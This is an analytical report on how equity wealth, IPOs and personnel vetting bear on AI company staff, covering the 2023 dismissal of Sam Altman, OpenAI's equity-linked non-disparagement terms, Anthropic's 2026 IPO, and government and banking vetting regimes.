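Bernstein studied nearly 2,000 companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, and measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it. Companies that went public did not produce fewer patents, but their patents were less influential over the next five years. Bernstein estimated the drop in quality at about 40%, as Andrews (2013) reported for Stanford's business school.

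According to Andrews, inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside, often by acquiring other firms. The total effect on innovation may therefore have been smaller than the decline in the companies' own research.

Sudden wealth is one possible reason for the departures, since people who have just become millionaires can afford to leave. Another is that managers became more cautious once they had to satisfy the stock market. Bernstein found that innovation fell more, and inventors were more likely to leave, at companies where different people served as chief executive and chair. Chief executives who don't also chair the board are usually less protected from shareholders, so this finding supports the second explanation, though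 it doesn't rule out the first.

### Early staff and later hires

None of these studies compared rich early employees with newer colleagues at the same company, so applying the findings to such a company requires inference. Colleagues who do the same work can differ enormously in wealth. Suppose two engineers each received $500,000 of shares on joining, one when a share was worth $1 and the other when it was worth $50. At $83 a share, the first holding is worth $41.5 million and the second $830,000.

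The Indian experiment bears on this most directly. The later engineer can see that the earlier one is much richer, but he can't see a fiftyfold difference in productivity. He might accept the gap because she took a risk by joining an unproven company, but the experiment didn't test that justification. The effects would almost certainly not be the same size at an AI company. A resentful researcher is less likely to skip work than to take a job with a rival or keep good ideas to himself.

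The encouraging result about managers' pay probably applies less well to AI companies than the discouraging one about peers' pay. An employee can hope to be promoted to a manager's salary, but if most of the manager's wealth comes from shares received for joining early, a promotion won't provide the same wealth. Learning about it therefore gives a new employee little reason to work harder.

Bernstein's results give reason to expect some early researchers to leave after an offering, but the 40% fall in quality is a poor forecast for an AI company because AI companies keep much of their best work secret instead of patenting it. The estimate also mainly describes companies that would have withdrawn their offerings if the market had fallen, whereas a company with eager investors might have gone public anyway. Where founders control the votes, as at Anthropic, shareholders can put less pressure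 on managers, but this doesn't stop a newly rich researcher from retiring.

Wealth could also affect who speaks up. An engineer with $41.5 million can risk angering her boss, while a new colleague who is still waiting for most of his shares has more reason to keep quiet. But she would lose far more than he would if a public warning lowered the share price. She may therefore be freer to raise a problem inside the company but more reluctant to disclose it outside.

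## Case reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, just as an investor was preparing to buy some of the employees' shares. Within days, almost all the employees had threatened to leave unless he returned. Three years later, Anthropic's public offering made thousands of its employees rich while they were still building its models.

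### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced that its board had lost confidence in Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. Four of the six directors had voted him out: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

Much of what outsiders now know comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He alleged that Altman and the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. Toner testified that the board had no single reason for firing Altman but saw a pattern in "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra.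 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", in testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". This account comes from Sutskever's sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

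The deposition also shows how little Sutskever had checked. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about a colleague's opinion on a safety review, but Sutskever never asked the colleague. He also passed on a story that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard it from another executive, and Sutskever didn't verify it. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham said in 2024 that it had only asked Altman to choose between two jobs. Calling a former employer is a basic check in hiring, yet the directors received this unverified story while deciding whether to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Sutskever now says that secondhand claims should be investigated further, and that an inexperienced board rushed the process.

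After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety or finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Both findings can be true because a board can dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust without proving misconduct. OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who oversaw the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

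The witnesses had their own interests, since Sutskever and Murati have both founded competing companies. Musk's lawyers also chose which questions to press. In May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, Fortune (2026) reported. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), so the trial didn't settle whether the allegations were true. Musk said he would appeal.

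Sutskever testified that, with few exceptions, whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, will be skilled in the use of power. He thought it "very hard for someone who would be described as a saint" to get there. He has seen only a few contests for control, though more than almost anyone else, and he lost the one he knows best.

### Why nearly everyone signed

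By the evening of Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. They threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. By late Tuesday, Altman had a deal to return.

Money is the obvious explanation for why employees wanted Altman back. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. For some employees, it was the first chance to sell shares they had earned over years of work. The sale looked doubtful while Altman was out and went ahead after he returned.

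Sutskever's behaviour shows how hard it is to infer a motive. He voted to dismiss Altman on Friday and had signed the letter by Monday. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reports that evidence unsealed in the lawsuit put his vested shares at $4 billion at the time. He testified that he had not worried about losing his equity, and that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Executives had told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman. Toner replied that letting it fail could be consistent with its mission, and Sutskever disagreed.

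He would have signed whether he wanted to save OpenAI for humanity's sake or to save $4 billion, so his signature doesn't reveal his motive. His earlier vote doesn't prove that he put principle above money, either, because he may not have known on Friday that his fortune was at risk. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

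Some people must have signed out of loyalty to Altman, and he and his allies worked to encourage that loyalty. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman phoning employees about an "evil coup". But Murati signed too, and she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman. So a person could have signed because they trusted him, or only because they thought the board had handled the matter badly.

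The second view was easy to hold because the board told employees almost nothing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got a clear account of Altman's lack of candour either, according to askhoma's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Employees had to choose between a boss they knew and four directors who would not explain themselves. They could also see which of their colleagues had signed. About 500 people had done so by early Monday, and as more signed, those who hadn't became more conspicuous.

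These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Who should have signed first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | People with the most shares to sell | New employees with nothing to sell signed just as quickly |
| Loyalty | People who had worked closely with Altman | Signers would have accepted any chief executive who could hold the company together |
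| Belief in the mission | People who thought a collapse would leave AI to less careful developers | Signers would have objected even if a careful organisation had taken over the work |
| Pressure from colleagues | Clusters of people in the same team | As many people would have signed in a secret ballot |

OpenAI could run part of this test by comparing each employee's vested shares with when they signed, but it hasn't published such a comparison. The result would still be ambiguous, because the people with the most shares had often worked with Altman the longest. Comparing signers with people who refused would help even less, since at most about 70 refused. No comparison between employees can show how the same people would have acted without shares to sell.

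Altman had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, so a wish to protect his shares can't explain why he fought to return. He had stakes in companies that might do business with OpenAI, but he also stood to regain control of one of the world's most important AI developers, so research on power is probably more relevant to his case than research on wealth.

### Vested equity and silence

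In May 2024 Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from disclosing the agreement's existence. OpenAI's documents allowed the company to cancel the vested equity of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days.

This threat differs from withholding a bonus because employees had already earned the equity, and at OpenAI it could be most of what a person owned. OpenAI could also make it hard for former employees to sell the shares they kept. The shares did not trade on an exchange, so employees could usually sell them only when OpenAI arranged a sale, and the company's documents let it exclude former staff from those sales.

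One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He kept the shares because OpenAI later changed its policy.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for Anthropic, said in a 2025 court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement, as Fortune (2025) reported.

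Within a week of the first Vox report, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity. It also released most former employees from the ban on criticising the company, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It later said former and current staff could take part in share sales on the same terms.

If everyone signs and keeps quiet, the company never has to carry out its threat, so OpenAI's defence that it never used the provision does not show that the threat had no effect. Nobody can count the warnings that former employees did not give, and the secrecy clause stopped them from explaining why they stayed silent.

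Anthropic had a milder version of the same practice. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that the company's severance agreements had routinely included a promise not to criticise it. He said Anthropic would stop including the promise routinely and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. According to McCandlish, the company had never tied these promises to vested equity, so an employee who refused to sign could lose severance pay but not equity they had already earned.

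### What Anthropic's staff own

*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held equity worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, at the November 2026 offering price of $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filing that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and 1.1 billion shares in other forms. Each option was worth about $80 at that price, so the options account for roughly $144 billion of the total and the other shares for roughly $91 billion.

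*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) also gives a headline figure of $430 billion. This may include the founders' shares. Adding their 1.69 billion shares and using the first day's closing price of $97.17 gives about $440 billion.

The average of $44 million is far more than a typical employee has, because early employees own most of the shares. Cameron cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 of them more than $100 million. If so, an employee in the middle of the ranking would have only about $10 million. The other 2,500 employees would have at most $25 billion between them, leaving at least $207 billion for the richer 2,800, an average of at least $74 million each. Some of the $232 billion probably also belongs to people who have left the company, which would inflate the $44 million average further.

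Most of this wealth is still on paper. Like most companies that go public, Anthropic has restricted when insiders can sell:

| Date | Shares that become available for sale |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million held by directors, officers, and current and former staff, excluding founders; each employee can sell up to 10% |
| 15 December and 5 January | Up to 303 million on each date |
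| 19 January and 2 February | Up to 353 million on each date |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion, including another 35% of employees' holdings |
| By mid-May 2027, or sooner after first-quarter results | Most other holders' remaining shares |
| By 18 November 2027, or sooner after third-quarter results | The founders' remaining shares, some of which they can sell around May |

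MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the share counts, and Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) gives the two final deadlines. The December to February releases also cover investors' shares, and many employees have to wait until spring to sell or give away most of theirs.

An employee with $10 million in shares who sells as soon as she can has $9 million left after the first day and $5.5 million left after the 2026 results. A warning that cut the share price by 5% would cost her $450,000 in January and $275,000 after the second sale. Anthropic's staff as a group therefore have the most to lose from bad news in the winter of 2026–27, and so the strongest reason to hope that a flaw in a model is minor.

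This incentive may be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%. An employee who has just seen that may not care much about another 5%. The founders have to wait longest to sell, which gives them more reason than most to fear a scandal that comes out later. But the seven founders took nearly $2 billion out in the offering, according to a CNBC report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires*. That is a little over 1% of what they owned.

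### The founders' pledge and employees' gifts

Anthropic's founders pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offering price, the pledges were worth $112 billion in total and would leave each founder with about $4 billion. Dario Amodei set out the idea in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

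In its filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, made a firmer commitment in 2025 by moving their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally.

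The pledge is better evidence about a founder's greed than about his judgement. Even a founder who keeps it has reasons to want a high share price, because the price determines how much the charities get. Anthropic's own charitable fund can also grow with the company's value, since the board may add 2% of the company to it each time that value rises by half above a set baseline. If people interpret evidence in favour of their own side, a founder who expects his shares to save lives may find it easier to talk himself into a risky release than one who only wants the money for himself.

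Employees give through a separate programme, and about half of them take part. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees donate, and one for each share from newer staff. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw $53 billion in matching shares. Those figures imply that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualified for the higher rate, and that staff have pledged a little under a tenth of their holdings. That share is generous by most standards, but it leaves employees' personal stakes almost as large as before.

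### Turning down money

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, because he gave up a large sum by leaving. His warning could also have lowered the value of the OpenAI shares he still owned from his previous job, though owning them made it easier for him to afford to resign. His forecast could still be wrong even if he was sincere.

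*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed at the company even though he agreed with Coxon about the danger. An employee may stay because he thinks he can do more good inside the company, or because leaving would cost him a fortune, and he may not know which reason matters more. Hubinger's reply does show that a senior employee could publicly agree with a harsh critic.

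Resignations like Coxon's are easy to notice (his post had more than 115 million views within two days), but employees who have the same worry and say nothing leave no record of it.

Companies have turned down money too. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. This put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, about 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue Anthropic earned in the first half of the year. But the department had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could have driven away other customers, and it carried out the threat. A federal court ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

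The refusal brought Anthropic some benefits. Its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, and giving in might have driven away researchers who had joined for its principles. Anthropic had made an earlier decision, in 2025, to stop selling to Chinese-owned companies. That cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, by Amodei's account, but it also kept Anthropic's models away from competitors.

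### Promises that weakened

OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. People familiar with the team told reporters that it never received that much. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned, and said it would spread the work across its research groups. Later that year OpenAI dissolved another team, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on that team, testified in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission without such work.

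OpenAI had also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. It removed the caps on investors' returns when it restructured in 2025. Altman said they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for its most important retreat. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors pressed ahead.

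Amodei told staff in a memo, which WIRED published in July 2025, that he had decided to seek investment from Gulf states, although he admitted that it would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the rule that no bad person should benefit from Anthropic's success.

The argument about competitors has some force, because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But competition and the money at stake grew together, so a company that had come to care mostly about money could offer the same explanation. A better test is what a company does when it can't use competition as an excuse. Limits on investors' returns, for example, don't slow research directly, but they make it harder to raise the billions that research now requires, so even that case is unclear. Lobbying is another test. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to a group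 that campaigns for AI safeguards, which fits its claim that it wants limits to apply to everyone, although rules can also suit a company that is already ahead.

Anthropic was small when it promised to pause, and it had little to lose by promising. By the time it withdrew the promise, keeping it could have put billions of dollars at risk. Nobody can know whether the same founders would have kept their word if the company had stayed poor, because a poor company might never have built a model dangerous enough to test the promise.

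## The record of vetting in intelligence, nuclear work and banking

Governments screened people for sensitive jobs long before AI companies existed. The United States vets people who handle its secrets and nuclear weapons, and Britain vets the people who run its banks.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides personnel security into three parts. Pre-trust measures, such as checks of criminal records and past jobs, come before an organisation gives someone access. In-trust measures, such as monitoring and confidential ways to report a colleague, come afterwards. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both. The interviews and references that AI companies describe are pre-trust measures. Martin once ran the British agency that advises on protective security, but he and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy".

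### Security clearances

Americans who need access to classified information fill in a long questionnaire about their jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with police, credit and employment records. For the most sensitive posts, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. In the spring of 2026, investigations for high-risk posts took 82 days on average, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). But about 80% of workers can start sooner, after preliminary checks.

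An official called an adjudicator then weighs the results against thirteen guidelines, which the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) set out. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Concern | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Divided loyalty | Allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, outside activities |
| Temptation or blackmail | Finances, sexual behaviour |
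| Reliability and self-control | Personal conduct, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct |
| Care with secrets | Handling of protected information, use of information technology |

Few problems disqualify an applicant automatically. Adjudicators consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, and whether someone could use it to pressure them. If doubt remains, adjudicators must refuse the applicant. They can judge loyalty only by looking for signs of disloyalty because, in the guidelines' words, "there is no positive test for allegiance".

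Refusals of security clearances are rare. The director of the office that hears contractors' appeals told a government committee that 98% of applications and reinvestigations succeed, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Before the government can refuse or revoke a contractor's clearance, it must state its reasons in writing. In one year his office reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong. The high pass rate could mean that unsuitable people seldom apply, or that vetting lets too many of them through.

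Investigators used to repeat the checks every few years, which left long gaps. In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of this work, replaced nearly all routine reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. When a check produces an alert, DCSA staff decide whether it is valid and deserves investigation. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators may help the person fix the problem, suspend the clearance or revoke it.

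Faster detection creates more work. The number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

### Nuclear weapons and the two-person rule

The US military requires further vetting for people who work with nuclear weapons, through the Personnel Reliability Program. A commander or other certifying official starts with the security investigation, then reviews the candidate's personnel file, gets an assessment from medical staff and interviews the candidate. After that, the people around the new member do most of the monitoring. Supervisors and colleagues must report heavy drinking, money trouble, a divorce that seems to be affecting someone's work, or anything else that casts doubt on a member's reliability. Medical staff must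 report relevant conditions and drugs, and members must report their own problems. The official can suspend a member the same day.

The programme's initial checks were not enough, because it later removed many people who had passed them. The physician Herbert Abrams found that in the 1970s and 1980s it disqualified several thousand people a year out of roughly 100,000, often for drug or alcohol abuse. But monitoring by colleagues works only if they are willing to report each other. In 2014 the Air Force found that more than 90 missile officers at one Montana base, all of them in the programme, had cheated on proficiency tests or known of the cheating and kept quiet.

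The two-person rule guards against failures of vetting. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach at once.

### Approval of senior bankers

Britain began its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, after a financial crisis for which almost no senior banker had faced a penalty. A bank that wants to appoint a chief executive, chair or other senior manager first checks the candidate's criminal record and finances and gets references from employers of the past six years. It then sends the regulators an application with a statement of what the candidate will be responsible for. The regulators assess the candidate's honesty, competence and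 financial soundness, sometimes in an interview, and can refuse the application. The bank must check every year whether each senior manager is still fit for the job. The bank itself certifies less senior staff who could do serious harm, and each certificate lasts a year.

If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can penalise the manager whose statement of responsibilities covers that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system that failed, leaving many customers unable to use them. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620. An AI company could similarly record which executive is responsible for testing a model before its release.

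The Bank of England's regulatory arm evaluated the regime in 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, since the firms were answering their own regulator. A better test would be to compare misconduct in firms that joined at different times, which researchers could do because the regime reached insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019.

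In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed making the regime cheaper, with fewer posts needing advance approval and faster decisions on the rest. The Treasury also wants to remove the yearly certificates from the law so that regulators can design something more flexible. The regulators planned the first changes for 2026, but others need legislation. The proposals keep senior managers personally accountable, so the government seems more willing to relax screening than to give up that accountability.

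### Spies who passed the checks

Most known insiders turn against their organisation after they join, according to Martin and Mercer. In a British government study of 120 insider cases, published in 2013, only about 6% had joined with the intention of abusing their access. Some of the most damaging American spies had served for years before they began:

| Spy | Joined | Began spying | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
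| John Walker, Navy | 1955 | 1967 | 1985 |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | 1962 | 1985 | 1994 |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | 1976 | 1979 | 2001 |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency | 1985 | Before she joined | 2001 |

No investigator in 1962 could have found evidence of what Ames would do 23 years later. His betrayal could still be a selection effect, if he had always been inclined to sell secrets. He passed two polygraph tests while spying. Montes is the only one of the four whom a perfect check of past conduct would have caught.

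*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people, about three per year. About 3.8 million people are now in continuous vetting, so at that rate there would be less than one new known spy a year per million people. This low rate is a poor measure of vetting's success, because it leaves out uncaught spies and includes offences, such as breaking export controls, that people can commit without a clearance. Nobody knows how many of the 3.8 million would have spied without vetting, or how many would-be spies it deterred from applying.

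### Warnings that nobody acted on

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons from cases in which insiders did serious harm. One is that organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to assume betrayal happens elsewhere. An AI company that hires for devotion to its mission could easily make the same mistake.

People also ignore even obvious warnings when reporting them is inconvenient. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues. But removing an officer took a lot of work, the army needed psychiatrists, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. Every formal evaluation he received was positive. Soldiers call this practice "packaged for export". A manager at an AI company has much the same incentives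 when rivals want to hire a troublesome researcher.

Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of employees who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had already worried a supervisor or colleague. That figure makes the saboteurs look easier to spot than they were, because the study began with known saboteurs and can't show how many harmless employees had worried their colleagues just as much. The guide as a whole has the same limitation, since it collects only failures.

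Even a trustworthy employee can become dangerous under threat. At the Northern Bank in Belfast, it took two managers to open the vault. In 2004 robbers took the families of two managers hostage and forced both men to help them steal £26 million. Insiders can also conspire willingly, as they did in about 10% of the crimes in one database. The two-person rule is therefore weakest against someone who can choose, persuade or threaten the second person.

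Hanssen worked in counterintelligence and could search the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need especially close monitoring.

The case of Bruce Ivins comes closest to the situation of a senior researcher at an AI company. He studied anthrax at an army laboratory, and the FBI concluded that he mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, he used access that he had been given because of his expertise. Bunn and Sagan think he probably did not mean to kill anyone and wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, which would have helped his vaccine research.

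A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed Ivins's medical records under a court order and reported in 2011. It found that his long history of mental illness and disturbing behaviour should have disqualified him from a clearance, and that the army could have discovered this if it had looked. Ivins had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a former colleague in 2000. But a loyalty test would probably have missed him, because he seems to have believed that his work protected the country. Such a test would probably also miss an AI researcher who secretly released a dangerous model to alert the public to its risks.

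### Four malicious people among 504

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are rare. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are malicious. A test catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | about 500 | about 504 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 4,495 | about 4,496 |

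Fewer than 1% of the people flagged are malicious. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose a tenth of its staff and still employ one malicious person. Investigating each of them for a week would take one investigator about ten years.

If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would cut the list to about 53 suspects, roughly 3 of them malicious. But it would also clear about one of the four malicious people the first test caught, so adding tests shortens the list but also misses more malicious people.

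The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, did a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than it thought likely in practice. Set to catch 8 of the spies, the test would fail 1,606 people. If it were adjusted to reduce false alarms, only about 40 people would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees, although fear of the test might deter some people or make them confess. The clearance guidelines now forbid officials to act against anyone solely because an examiner thinks the polygraph shows deception.

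Most real alerts are also minor. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026 and that only 2% were high-risk. That still leaves about 10,000 high-risk alerts, though such an alert does not prove wrongdoing.

Personality tests have the same problem. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. A difference that small is almost useless for finding five people among 5,000, because nearly everyone with a high score will be harmless.

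Safeguards avoid this problem because nobody has to identify the malicious people. If copying model weights required two randomly chosen employees, the chance that both were malicious would be about one in 1.25 million, compared with one in 1,000 for a single employee. Real pairs are not random, as the Belfast robbery showed, so the advantage would be smaller. The company would inconvenience honest staff with this rule, but it would not falsely accuse 500 of them.

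### What vetting costs

Vetting drives away some good candidates. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, admits that many qualified people have given up on government jobs because of the process, though it has no count of them. Vetting can also cause delays after hiring. A contractor's representative complained in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some cleared employees from moving to new projects.

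Some employees hide problems that they think could cost them their clearance. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, calls the fear of losing a clearance over mental health a "pervasive myth". The guidelines forbid officials to count counselling alone against anyone. But a soldier who believes the myth may avoid seeing a doctor, so the system can make people less reliable and leave officials with worse information. This fear is probably harder to dispel in the Personnel Reliability Program, because its medical staff do report to the official who can suspend a member.

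Foreign-born people and those with relatives abroad face more suspicion. The Cato Institute, a think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 (about 60%) were foreign-born, far above immigrants' share of the population. But about 45 million immigrants lived in the United States in 2019, roughly 50,000 for every foreign-born spy on the list. Screening by birthplace would also miss many spies, since most Americans who spy for other countries were born in the United States (65% in an older study that Secrecy News summarised). The guidelines officially rule out discrimination by national origin, yet having a parent in certain countries can still count against an applicant. AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, so this suspicion would harm them more than most employers.

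Vetting also collects people's secrets. Officials may look at applicants' public social media posts, and people with clearances must report many of their foreign trips and contacts. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background records on 21.5 million people, including details of their debts, drug use and mental health. The theft gave a foreign power the kind of information that vetting is meant to stop it from exploiting.

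Governments can use clearances to punish opponents. In 1954 officials revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the atomic bomb and then opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, because the process had been unfair. In 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a letter about his opponent's son. Some former officials sit on the boards of defence contractors, and in March 2026 an industry representative complained that the government had still given companies no guidance on how to handle them. A government in dispute with an AI company could pressure it in the same way if the company's directors or researchers needed clearances.

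### Tests of judgement at the top

Clearances and the Personnel Reliability Program apply most strictly to people who carry out decisions. The clearance guidelines exempt the president, the vice-president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. This makes sense in a democracy, because officials who could refuse a clearance to an elected leader could overrule the voters. But the president is also exempt from the two-person rule and can order a missile launch alone, although two officers must turn their switches to carry it out. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

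Someone can also satisfy all thirteen guidelines and still make bad decisions. The guidelines cover sound judgement, but adjudicators assess it mostly from people's private lives, such as their debts, drinking and choice of friends. An AI executive with no debts, no foreign ties and a clean record could sincerely underestimate a model's danger and release it.

British bank regulators come closer to testing the people at the top, since they assess whether chief executives and chairs are competent. This is hard to do well. Under an earlier version of the system, regulators interviewed Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, and let him chair the Co-operative Bank. In 2013, after the bank had nearly collapsed, he told members of Parliament that it had assets of £3 billion, when the correct figure was £47 billion.

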